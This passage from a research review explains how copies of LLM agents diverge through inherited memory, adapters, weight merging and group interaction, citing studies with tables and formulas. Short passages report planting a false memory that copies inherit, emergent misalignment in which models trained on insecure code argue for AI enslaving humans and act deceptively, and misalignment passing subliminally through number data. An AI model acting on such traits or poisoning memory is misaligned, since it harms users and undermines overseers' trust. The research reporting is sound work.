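Alisch and colleagues also swapped agents' memories inside a running world, this time along with their conversation histories. In a 24-hour control run, an agent called Jacquelynn sent 53 messages addressed to particular agents, all to one partner. When she kept her persona but received the memory and conversations of an agent called Leonard, she sent 1,148 such messages, 10% to her old partner and 37% to Leonard's regular contacts. On average over four such swaps, the agents' choice between private messages and public posts moved 93% of the way to the donor agent's, compared with 13% when the researchers swapped only personas.

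Still, exchanging personas changed the number of actions as much as exchanging memories and conversations did. These averages come from only two pairs of agents. The conversation histories may also explain much of the result, since a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. An operator who copied the memory store without the conversations might see a smaller change.

### What a copy inherits with the store

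When an operator copies an agent together with its memory store, the copy inherits what the original learned. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist associated with the idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

In the urn model, copying a parent's memory store can make a large difference. Suppose a parent's urn holds nine notes for refunds and one for replacements. A copy that starts with a new urn could settle at any share of refund notes between 0 and 1. Copies that receive the parent's urn will settle at shares that average 0.9, with at least two thirds of them within about 0.1 of that average.

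| Notes the copy starts with | Average long-run share of refunds | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| One for each option | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Nine for refunds, one for replacements | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Ten for each option | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Inherited learning also changes what selection has to work with. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models two lineages after a change in the environment, one of which already behaves in the best way. In each generation, the other lineage learns and passes on a fixed fraction λ of the improvement it still needs:

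f_{t+1} = f_t + λ(p_new − f_t)

where f_t is its behaviour in generation t and p_new is the best behaviour. Suppose the best policy is to grant 90% of late claims, the poorly adapted lineage grants 40%, and λ is 0.2. The lineage will grant 50% in the next generation, 58% in the one after that and about 85% after ten. In the Price equation, this improvement belongs to the transmission term. It also shrinks the gap between the two lineages from 50 points to about 5, which leaves selection little to choose between.

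Copies inherit bad memories in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker needs to plant a false memory only once, because later copies inherit it. A copy may also inherit private information about its ancestors' users. If the shop's owner sold a copy of C with its memory store, the buyer could receive the names and complaints of the shop's customers.

Copying a file preserves every note, but many systems instead ask the old agent to write a summary for its successor. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied what such notes lose over a series of successors. The limit on a note's length explained some of the loss, but most of it arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. An agent that could read the original record recovered most of what was missing. Handover notes therefore introduce changes that build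 up unless the operator also passes on the record.

Even so, a series of short messages can carry useful knowledge. In *Language and Experience* (2025), ten generations of agents played ten video games, with each generation passing written advice to the next. Performance rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though there were setbacks in two games. In one of these, players could survive with either of two strategies, and a message that described only one could discourage successors from trying the other. Inherited memory can thus preserve an ancestor's arbitrary choice, much as the urn does. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that new agents could learn some of the languages that earlier agents had developed. Some of the new agents that learned them were unable to construct such a language alone.

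An exact copy of the memory store may still have a different effect if the new agent runs on another model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests this by comparing a model reading its predecessor's store with the same model reading a store it wrote itself. Agents with identical weights avoid this problem if they also use the same search software.

Whether inheritance helps depends on what the next generation would receive without it. *AgentGA* (2026) had successive agents write programs for competitions and measured the average share of human competitors they beat. Agents that inherited their parents' working files beat 71.13%. When every agent started from scratch and the system just kept the best solutions, the figure was 65.76% under the same stopping rule and 67.25% with more rounds. A single agent in one long conversation beat 61.20%. The evidence that inheritance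 improves on starting from scratch is weaker than the evidence that the full system improves on a single agent.

Scores were slightly lower with memory than without it in *EvoPool* (2026), where agents write an evolving pool of programs that label data. The score was 0.5826 when the agents started afresh in each generation, 0.5688 when they received a short note of lessons, and 0.5428 when they had a fuller memory. The paper's explanation is that the surviving programs already contained most of the information, so the notes mainly amplified what selection had already acted on.

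### Merged and shared stores

Unlike genes, memories can pass between any two agents at any time. An operator can combine the memory stores of several parent agents, or give an old agent the notes of a new one. If one agent has learned about grinders and another about kettles, an agent with both sets of notes can handle either. But merging also averages out conflicting habits. If one store has nine notes for refunds and one for replacements, and another has one for refunds and nine for replacements, the merged store has ten of each. The last row of the table above describes copies that start with this merged store and have lost the habits of both parents.

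*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested pooled experience in programming agents that modify their own software. In each round, the system chose two parent agents and combined the records of their code changes, attempts and failures. Each parent then used the pool to produce an improved version of itself. In the comparison system, an agent could learn only from its own lineage. After both systems had produced the same number of agents, the best agent solved 71.0% of a standard set of programming tasks with pooling and 56.7% without it. The best agent with pooling drew on the work of 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the best agent in the other system.

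These agents inherited code changes as well as experience, so memory was only part of the cause. The comparison also seems to rest on one run of each system, each costing an estimated $13,000, so luck may explain some of the gap. Pooling did not make the agents equally good. The fifth-best agent trailed the best by 12.7 points with pooling and 11.7 points without it, perhaps because each parent applied the shared experience to its own code.

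A permanently shared store would remove more of the differences. Suppose twenty agents draw from one urn and add their notes to it. At any moment they all have the same chance of giving a refund, so V_B is zero and selection among them has no effect. Their shared refund rate still depends on luck, so twenty shops with one urn each would end up with very different policies. The lasting variation would then be between shops, and only selection among whole shops could act on it.

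A shared record can let knowledge accumulate beyond the life of any one agent. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built long lines of related works when they could reuse and extend what others had written. When they could pass on ideas only through messages, these lines stayed short and fragmented.

Operators can also share some of the memory and keep the rest private. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested ShareMem, which pools general experience from many users' agents but retrieves each user's personal preferences only for that user. Sharing helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, and a larger pool did not always improve performance. Agents built this way can learn the same lesson about faulty grinders and still differ in how they treat their own customers.

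## What does fine-tuning copies in different directions add?

Prompts and memory change what a model reads, while fine-tuning changes the weights that process it.

### The size of an adapter

Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Fine-tuning adds a change to each one:

W′ = W + ΔW

In full fine-tuning, every number in ΔW can take any value. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, proposed a much smaller kind of adapter. It freezes W and builds the change from two narrow matrices:

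ΔW = BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The number r is the rank. (Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scale.)

Together, A and B contain r(n_in + n_out) numbers, compared with n_in × n_out in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size, W has 16,777,216 numbers, 256 times as many as the adapter's 8 × 8,192 = 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* could reduce the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

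An adapter's small size limits what it can learn. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the weight matrix to eight, and matrix B turns those eight into corrections to the output, so the adapter can respond to only eight patterns in its input.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, and a new copy behaves exactly like the base model. The random numbers matter from the first step, however. Let G be the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest as W changes. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η produces

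ΔW = −η G AᵀA

where full fine-tuning would produce −ηG. The extra factor keeps roughly the part of G that lies in the eight directions A happened to start with, out of 4,096. Two copies with different random numbers in A therefore learn somewhat different things from the same letter.

### Four ways to train copies apart

To get two copies with different weights, the shop's owner can train them on different letters. She can also use the same letters but different rewards, such as customer ratings for one copy and money saved for the other. She can keep the letters and rewards the same and change only the random seed, which sets the starting values of A and the order of the letters. Or she can skip training and add random numbers to the weights.

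The random seed of a training run has a lasting effect on the weights, so unlike sampling noise, it contributes to V_B and carries over to every copy of the adapter. Two runs on the same data would differ too, so one run per dataset can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed.

### Copies trained on their own answers

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made three copies of a model to propose answers to maths problems and three to criticise them. For each of 500 problems, the proposers answered first. Each critic then read a summary of the other agents' answers and wrote a new answer. The researchers treated the majority final answer as correct without checking it against the real solution. They then trained each proposer on its own first answers that matched the majority. They trained each critic on debates in which its final answer matched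 the majority, including some where the first answer had been different.

The proposers started with identical weights and prompts, so their first answers differed only because of sampling noise. Training on those answers turned the random differences into lasting differences in the weights, much as saving a note can preserve them in memory. Subramaniam and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how a small lead in one topic can grow. In each round, a copy's skill at a topic increases by a percentage equal to that topic's share of its total skill. Skills of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 therefore become 0.56, 0.39 and 0.39. The leading topic's share rises from 40% to about 42%, and it keeps rising if the process repeats.

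They compared this with training one copy and letting three instances of it debate. The table shows what percentage of 500 competition problems each system solved after at most one round of training. All four systems used debate.

| Model | No training | One trained copy | Separate proposers, no trained critics | Separate proposers and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
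| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

The full method beat one trained copy by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single gain is conclusive, but all four models improved. Without trained critics, the separately trained proposers did no better than one trained copy for any of the four models. The gain after one round seems to come from training critics for their role, not just from using different proposers.

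Variety may matter more in later rounds. After five rounds, the full method raised Phi-3 from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single copy stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. Raising its temperature to 2 did not close the gap. All four models are now old, and newer ones may gain less.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity in four ways. One is the average of −log p(y), where y is another agent's answer and p(y) is the probability that the agent under test gives it. If the other agent's answers follow the distribution q, this average equals

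H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the other agent's answers are. The divergence KL(q‖p) is zero when both agents have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The sum of the two increased over the rounds, but either term could have caused this. The other three measures used embeddings, the share of agents that disagreed with the majority, and divergences estimated by a separate model. Variety measured by embeddings and by disagreement held steady among separately trained agents but fell sharply among instances of one trained copy. None of the four measures subtracts the variety within each agent, so they can't be used to calculate V_B.

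### Narrower copies in a more varied population

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. It makes rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable, which can narrow a copy's output even among answers that are equally good. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Their update rule implies that the logit of answer c changes, on average, in proportion to

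π_c (r_c − r̄)

where π_c is the answer's current probability, r_c its reward and r̄ the average reward.

Suppose a copy uses one correct method with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.3, and makes a mistake with probability 0.2. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a mistake gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Training changes the three logits in the proportions +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Both correct methods gain, but the more common one gains more, so its lead grows. Learning stops once the mistakes are gone, because every answer then gets the average reward, and the larger lead remains.

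Fine-tuning copies in different directions can make them differ more from one another while each copy's own choices vary less. Let p be a copy's probability of choosing the first of two methods. The variance within copies, V_W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the copies, and the variance between copies, V_B, is the variance of p. They always sum to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. If every copy starts at 0.5, V_W is 0.25 and V_B is zero. If training moves half the copies to 0.9 and half to 0.1, V_W falls to 0.09 and V_B rises to 0.16. The pooled answers are as varied as before, but repeatability, which is V_B's share of the total variance, has risen from 0 to 0.64.

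This happens only if something pushes the copies in different directions. When copies of one base model train for the same reward, the method that starts out more common tends to become dominant in all of them, and both variances shrink. Different data or rewards can make the copies diverge, and so can chance if the two methods start out almost equally common. The experiment with proposers and critics fits the pattern of narrow copies in a varied group, but it trained each agent to imitate selected answers, which is similar to reinforcement learning but not the same.

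### Random changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning explores by sampling different answers from one set of weights. Evolution strategies explore by changing the weights. Starting from a parent with weights θ, the software creates N offspring by adding random numbers σε_n to all the weights and scores each one on the task. It then moves the parent:

θ_new = θ + a × (1/N) Σ s_n ε_n

Here a is the step size and s_n is the offspring's score after subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The parent moves towards offspring that scored above the average and away from those that scored below it.

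*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this method to models with billions of weights and reports strong results on several benchmarks. Earlier theory had given reasons to doubt that the method could work on large models, since one analysis found that the difficulty grows with the square of the number of weights.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, describe how a parent can improve even when all its offspring are consistently worse than it is. They explain that a random change in so many dimensions usually does harm, but the differences between the offspring still contain information about good directions.

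In an invented example, a perturbation has 10,000 dimensions that matter and lowers every offspring's score by almost the same amount, about 10 points. One direction is useful, and random differences along it give the offspring's scores a standard deviation of 1 point. Even the best of 30 offspring will then score about 8 points below the parent. But the harmful parts of the perturbations are unrelated to the scores, so they mostly cancel in the weighted average, while the useful parts add up. With the best step size, the parent gains about 0.75 points.

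An operator who copied the best offspring would have lost 8 points. Evolution strategies succeed here because they combine all the offspring into one new parent, which also returns V_B to zero after every update.

Ordinary selection can work when some random changes are useful as they are. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that such changes are very rare in small models but common in large, well-trained ones. Its method makes many randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the best ones and combines their answers by vote. The results were competitive with standard reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies.

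*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a later, less encouraging test. The researchers made 300 randomly perturbed copies of each of 18 models, kept the 20 copies of each that scored highest on a set of school maths problems, and tested those on different problems. For 12 of the 18 models, some of the selected copies still beat the original. On average, only 20% of the selected copies did so, and most had scored well on the first set by luck.

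Passing a random perturbation on to a copy takes very little information. A random-number generator gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so anyone who has the base model needs only the seed and the size of the perturbation to rebuild billions of changed weights.

### Merging copies and reversing traits

Two copies trained from one base can be parents of a third without exchanging any text. Subtracting the base weights from a trained copy's weights leaves its task vector, τ, in the terminology of *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A merged copy has the weights

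θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

where θ₀ stands for the base weights and the λ's set the strength of each parent's contribution.

In sexual reproduction, offspring get each copy of a gene whole from one parent. Merging instead blends the parents' weights, which reduces variation. If an operator replaced every agent with the average of two parents picked at random, and behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, V_B would halve each round.

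Averaging keeps more of each parent's changes when those changes are more similar. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared adapters trained separately on Qwen3-8B. The average cosine similarity between their weight changes was 0.463 for reasoning about knowledge and 0.245 for search tasks, well above what unrelated changes would give. If two changes are equally large and have a similarity of c, their average keeps (1 + c)/2 of each one along its own direction. This is 73% and 62% for these adapters, compared with 50% for unrelated ones. Adding the changes instead of averaging them keeps each at full strength but moves the model further from its base.

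Adapters also have to be merged with some care. Averaging the B's and A's separately gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the last two terms combine parts that never trained together. Averaging the products avoids this, but the result can have twice the rank. An operator who merges for many generations must therefore compress the adapters or accept ever larger ones.

Researchers have used the same arithmetic on personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a copy trained for one trait, then adds the difference to other models at a chosen strength. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each adapter affected its own trait most but also affected others. Multiplying an adapter by −1 roughly reversed its effect, and adding two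 adapters together changed both traits. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, scores on a knowledge test became much more likely to fall once the combined strength exceeded about twice that of one adapter.

Training itself also changed the models' behaviour. A control adapter, trained with an instruction not to shift any of the five traits, changed how often the Llama model wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection. The change was almost as large as the one from the adapter for high agreeableness.

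*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a similar common effect inside 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained for a different trait. For each copy, the researchers averaged the difference between its internal activity and the base model's over 50 neutral prompts. One shared direction made up about 52% of the length of these differences. This direction alone would give two copies a similarity of about 0.27 (0.52²). A shared shift changes the population's average but adds nothing to V_B.

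Opposite traits did not correspond to opposite directions in that experiment. After the researchers removed the shared part, pairs such as caring about humans and acquiring resources were no more opposed than random pairs. But in *Persona Cartography*, every adapter that raised a trait pointed partly away from the one that lowered it. The results may differ because the first experiment measured internal activity and *Persona Cartography* measured weights. The training data may also matter, because the adapters lay on opposite sides of the base model only when one teacher model had written both the preferred and the rejected answers. An operator can't assume that every trained trait will have a usable opposite.

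### When training changes more than its target

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The trained model also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Betley and colleagues averaged the result over ten training runs with different seeds. Copies trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did copies trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

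Training on insecure code also has a different effect from removing a model's restraints. Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) report that copies trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. Copies trained to comply with such requests do so, but don't show the same broad misalignment. Two copies could therefore get similar general safety scores but be unsafe in different situations.

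The base model seems to influence where the side effects appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted a trained copy's score on individual questions from the original model's internal activity while reading them. They also tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and was better aligned. Retraining with another schedule may therefore give a copy with much the same side effects.

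Selection during reinforcement learning can also produce unintended traits. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least 50% of the time in training, the trained copies followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The copies had the same base model and reward, so the difference came from the training data.

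Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking because the suggestions were not part of the reward. The name fits imperfectly, since following the suggestions helped to earn the reward. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic earns more by following suggestions that are right more often than that. The researchers' simulation is a cleaner case, because the trait it gave to some answers had no effect on reward. The trait was more common among good answers and spread with them.

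They also followed 15 features of another small model's internal activity during 20 updates. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that correlated with mistakes became weaker. The selection term of the Price equation, estimated from samples, matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation holds by definition, the match confirms only that the sampling was accurate.

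### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

A trait can also pass from one copy to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The new copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Misalignment passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed through worked solutions to maths problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless solutions.

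The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different bases. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student with the same base but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A simplified version starts with a student at weights θ₀ and a teacher at θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. For any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

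ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this change and δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative, so imitation can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input. The argument doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its J is different. The theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't guarantee that a student will acquire any particular trait.

Later work has questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the use of adapters. Many of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the paper points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) agrees in part. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt, full fine-tuning barely passed it on. But full fine-tuning on 10,000 number sequences did pass on a preference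 that the researchers created by adding a trained vector to the teacher's internal activity. The effect was weaker than with adapters when the preference was for owls or cats, and about as strong when it was for dogs. Each of these comparisons used one seed.

The theorem may explain part of this pattern. It assumes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's, but a prompted teacher has the same weights and a different context. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity is closer to changing its weights.

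Agents built on the same base model can inherit traits by training on one another's output, and the operator may not notice. The shop's owner could give B a persona, train A on B's letters and then delete the persona. If A's adapter has picked up a trait of the persona, A will keep it, and so will any copies made of A.

### The same trait from a prompt and from training

Few experiments compare copies given a trait by prompt with copies given the same trait by fine-tuning. Subramaniam and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they gave debating agents identity labels in their prompts instead of training them. Llama 3 solved 50.8% of the problems with labels, 51.6% in plain debate and 57.4% with separately trained agents. However, the labels gave each agent only a number and the role of proposer or critic. Prompts that also told the proposers to think differently from one another could probably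 do better.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye et al., 2026) suggests that getting a persona from a model's weights may not require training. Ye et al. isolated parts of a model's existing weights that express a persona, and these matched the intended personas better than methods that rely on outside knowledge.

*Persona Cartography* directly compares prompting with fine-tuning as ways to lower openness. An 8-billion-weight Llama model held 15-turn conversations with a system prompt that asked for low openness, with an adapter trained for it, or with neither. The prompt reduced openness at first, but the model drifted back to its usual level. The adapter's effect stayed stable to the end. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues saw a similar fading in their prompted ADHD personas. Prompts may lose their effect because they become a smaller part of the context as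 the conversation grows, while an adapter applies the same weights to every token.

The researchers did not make the prompt and the adapter equally strong at the start, and they ran only 20 conversations in each condition. A stronger prompt, or one repeated every few turns, might have lasted as well as the adapter did.

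## Do copies stay different when they interact?

When agents work together, what each one writes becomes part of the others' context. Suppose the shop's copies start posting their replies in a shared channel. A copy that used to offer refunds now sees mostly replies offering replacements before it answers, so it becomes more likely to offer a replacement too.

How much the copies still differ depends on what else is in the context. Suppose each copy's refund rate is a weighted average of the rate its own prompt would produce, with weight s, and the group's average rate, with weight 1 − s. Differences between copies are then multiplied by s, and V_B by s². If s is one half, V_B falls to a quarter of its original size. If the copies differed only in a few notes and messages from the channel crowd those out, both s and V_B approach zero.

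Some tasks instead encourage copies to differ, because they reward each copy for doing what the others don't. If three copies share one queue of letters and all answer the same letter, two of the replies are useless.

### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested the first process with a naming game. The software repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group of 24, all copies of one model. Each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees the other's choice. Each agent's prompt contains the results of its last five games but doesn't mention the group.

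The game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group, but the groups agreed anyway. With three of the four models, all now old, groups settled on a single letter by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once a group had agreed, each agent's memory contained the same letter five times, so the agents' contexts were practically identical again.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, though interchangeable letters would have won about equally often. This happened even with models that showed no significant preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M on 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, statistically indistinguishable from half. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched.

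In the third game, agents began to favor M on average. Those that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. Each additional choice of M then made later matches on M more likely.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only when their memories are empty. The bias lies in how each agent responds to its history, so an operator who tests one fresh copy will miss it.

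They also added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of these, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. An ordinary newcomer with a different habit would usually give it up after its first mismatch, so a new variant can last in such a group only if something, such as an instruction in its prompt, stops it from adapting.

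### Why large groups are predictable

Copies that converge within a group can still differ from copies in other groups. In the earlier example of shops whose agents shared one urn of notes, chance gave each shop its own policy, so selection could still act on whole shops. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that these differences between groups can also disappear when the groups are large.

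The researchers used the same game with two words, so a memory of up to five games could take 1,365 forms. For each form, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. This let them run groups of thousands of agents with little compute. The simulations closely matched games in which the model itself made every choice.

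The table shows the results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African". A single agent with no memory was neutral between the two words. The last column is calculated from the second.

| Agents in the group | Share of runs that settled on "African" | Chance that two groups settle on the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

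Playing in a group could also strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

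To explain the effect of size, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large group:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k and the second counts agents that enter it. Each agent still chooses at random, but the equation has no random term, because in a very large group the share of agents that make each choice equals the probability of that choice.

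In a finite group, the share of agents choosing each word fluctuates by chance. If each of N agents independently chooses a word with probability 1/2, the share that choose it has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.16 for ten agents and 0.016 for a thousand. With ten agents, a few lucky matches can easily outweigh a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories, but with a thousand the bias determines the outcome.

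The equation usually has two resting points, one for agreement on each word. For most combinations of model and words, a group that starts with empty memories moves towards agreement on the favoured word, though in some of them agreement on the other word is also stable. In a few cases the group failed to agree. For example, large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "less" or "more". Any differences between agents should be short-lived even in these cases, because an agent's memory is replaced every five games.

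The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The pattern held at other temperatures, so more sampling noise in each agent would not restore the variety between groups. The pattern may not extend to behaviour less constrained than a choice between two words. In Alisch and colleagues' repeated worlds, for instance, most of the lasting relationships among fifty agents formed in only one world out of ten.

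### Discussions with and without a leader

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied a freer kind of interaction in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three agents, usually running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a research topic for several rounds and then produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each way of organising the discussion.

They measured variety mainly with the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different items in a set, but also with the proposals' average distance from one another and from their common centre. When five experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the Vendi score matched their judgement in 87% of cases. All these measures compare the final proposals of separate discussions, so they measure differences between groups, not between agents within a group.

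The transcripts give some evidence that agents in a group become alike. When a senior agent led the discussion, the other agents' contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in leaderless groups of agents prompted as PhD students. Phrases such as "Building on" opened a contribution in about 61% of the leader-led discussions, while phrases that signal disagreement did so in fewer than 1%. However, the leader had told the others what to cover, so some of this similarity comes from following those instructions.

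To check whether sampling noise could explain the differences, Chen and colleagues ran discussions with and without a leader at three temperatures. These are the average Vendi scores within a topic:

| Temperature | No leader | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.7 | 3.09 | 2.29 |
| 1.0 | 3.45 | 2.79 |

Leaderless groups produced more varied proposals at every temperature. The structure of the discussion explained 42% of the variance in scores, and temperature explained 13.5%. The gap between the structures did not depend significantly on temperature.

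Even the 13.5% may overstate the effect of temperature. The scores at 0.3 and 1.0 are almost the same, and only those at 0.7 are lower, although randomness should increase steadily with temperature. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier set of experiments, so the dip may reflect some other difference between the two sets. In Yao's comparison of personas and temperature, the variety of opinions barely increased between 0.7 and 1.0, which also suggests a small effect.

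The claim that a leader reduces variety is less secure than the table suggests. A comparison with mixed-model groups elsewhere in the paper implies a score of only 1.66 for leaderless groups at 0.7, below the leader-led score. Leader-led groups also scored higher, 6.93 to 5.57, when Chen and colleagues pooled the proposals from all topics. The new runs at 0.3 and 1.0 are better evidence for the claim, but they cover one model and one kind of task.

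Chen and colleagues also recommend letting agents write in private before they talk. With GPT-5.1, private writing scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for a standard discussion, but a format in which every agent saw the whole conversation from the start scored 2.82. With DeepSeek-V3 and agents prompted as senior researchers, that format again scored higher than private writing, at 3.13 compared with 2.67.

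The scores compare groups, so this result is possible even if agents within each group become more alike by reading one another's text. Suppose single drafts have variance V. If each group follows whoever speaks first, the groups' proposals also have variance V. If each group instead averages three independent drafts, the variance falls to V/3. Copying the first speaker can therefore make agents more alike within each group while keeping the groups further apart than averaging would. It is uncertain whether this happened in these discussions, because nobody measured how much the first speaker influenced each proposal.

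### A bar that is too small

The El Farol bar problem is a standard example of a task that rewards agents for choosing differently from one another. Each agent decides whether to go to a bar that is pleasant unless too many others go. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that the problem is also called the minority game when the bar holds half of the agents. If all agents reason identically from the same information, they either all go and overcrowd the bar or all stay at home and miss a pleasant evening.

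Suppose there are 20 agents and the ideal attendance is 12. One solution is for every agent to go with probability 0.6. Attendance then averages 12, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the agents have no lasting differences. Another is for 12 agents to always go and 8 to never go. Attendance is then exactly 12 every night, and all the variance in behaviour is between agents. Average attendance is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether copies have become different.

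Randomising works only if the agents' choices are independent. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of attendance is

N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 20 copies each attend with probability 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions raises the standard deviation of attendance from 2.2 to 7.1. Their decisions could easily be correlated if they read the same attendance figures and draw the same conclusions from them.

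In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) blame this kind of correlation for poor results in groups of three or four agents. The bar was overcrowded in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. If three agents each independently went with probability 1/3 to a bar that holds one, they would overcrowd it in only 25.9% of rounds.

That baseline minimises trouble at the bar, but the prompt told agents to maximise their own points. An agent won a point for going when there was room or staying at home when the bar was overcrowded, and otherwise lost one. Suppose there are three agents and one place, and each agent goes with probability p. Going wins if both others stay (probability (1 − p)²), and staying wins if both others go (probability p²). These probabilities are equal at p = 1/2, where the bar is overcrowded half the time. The smaller models' result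 is close to what the scoring encourages. The larger models did worse than that, though Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in other ways.

They also sorted the 154 agents by behaviour into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. But the agents had different personality prompts, one of which described a cautious person who avoids crowds. The types therefore don't show that identical agents can take on different roles.

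### What separates identical agents

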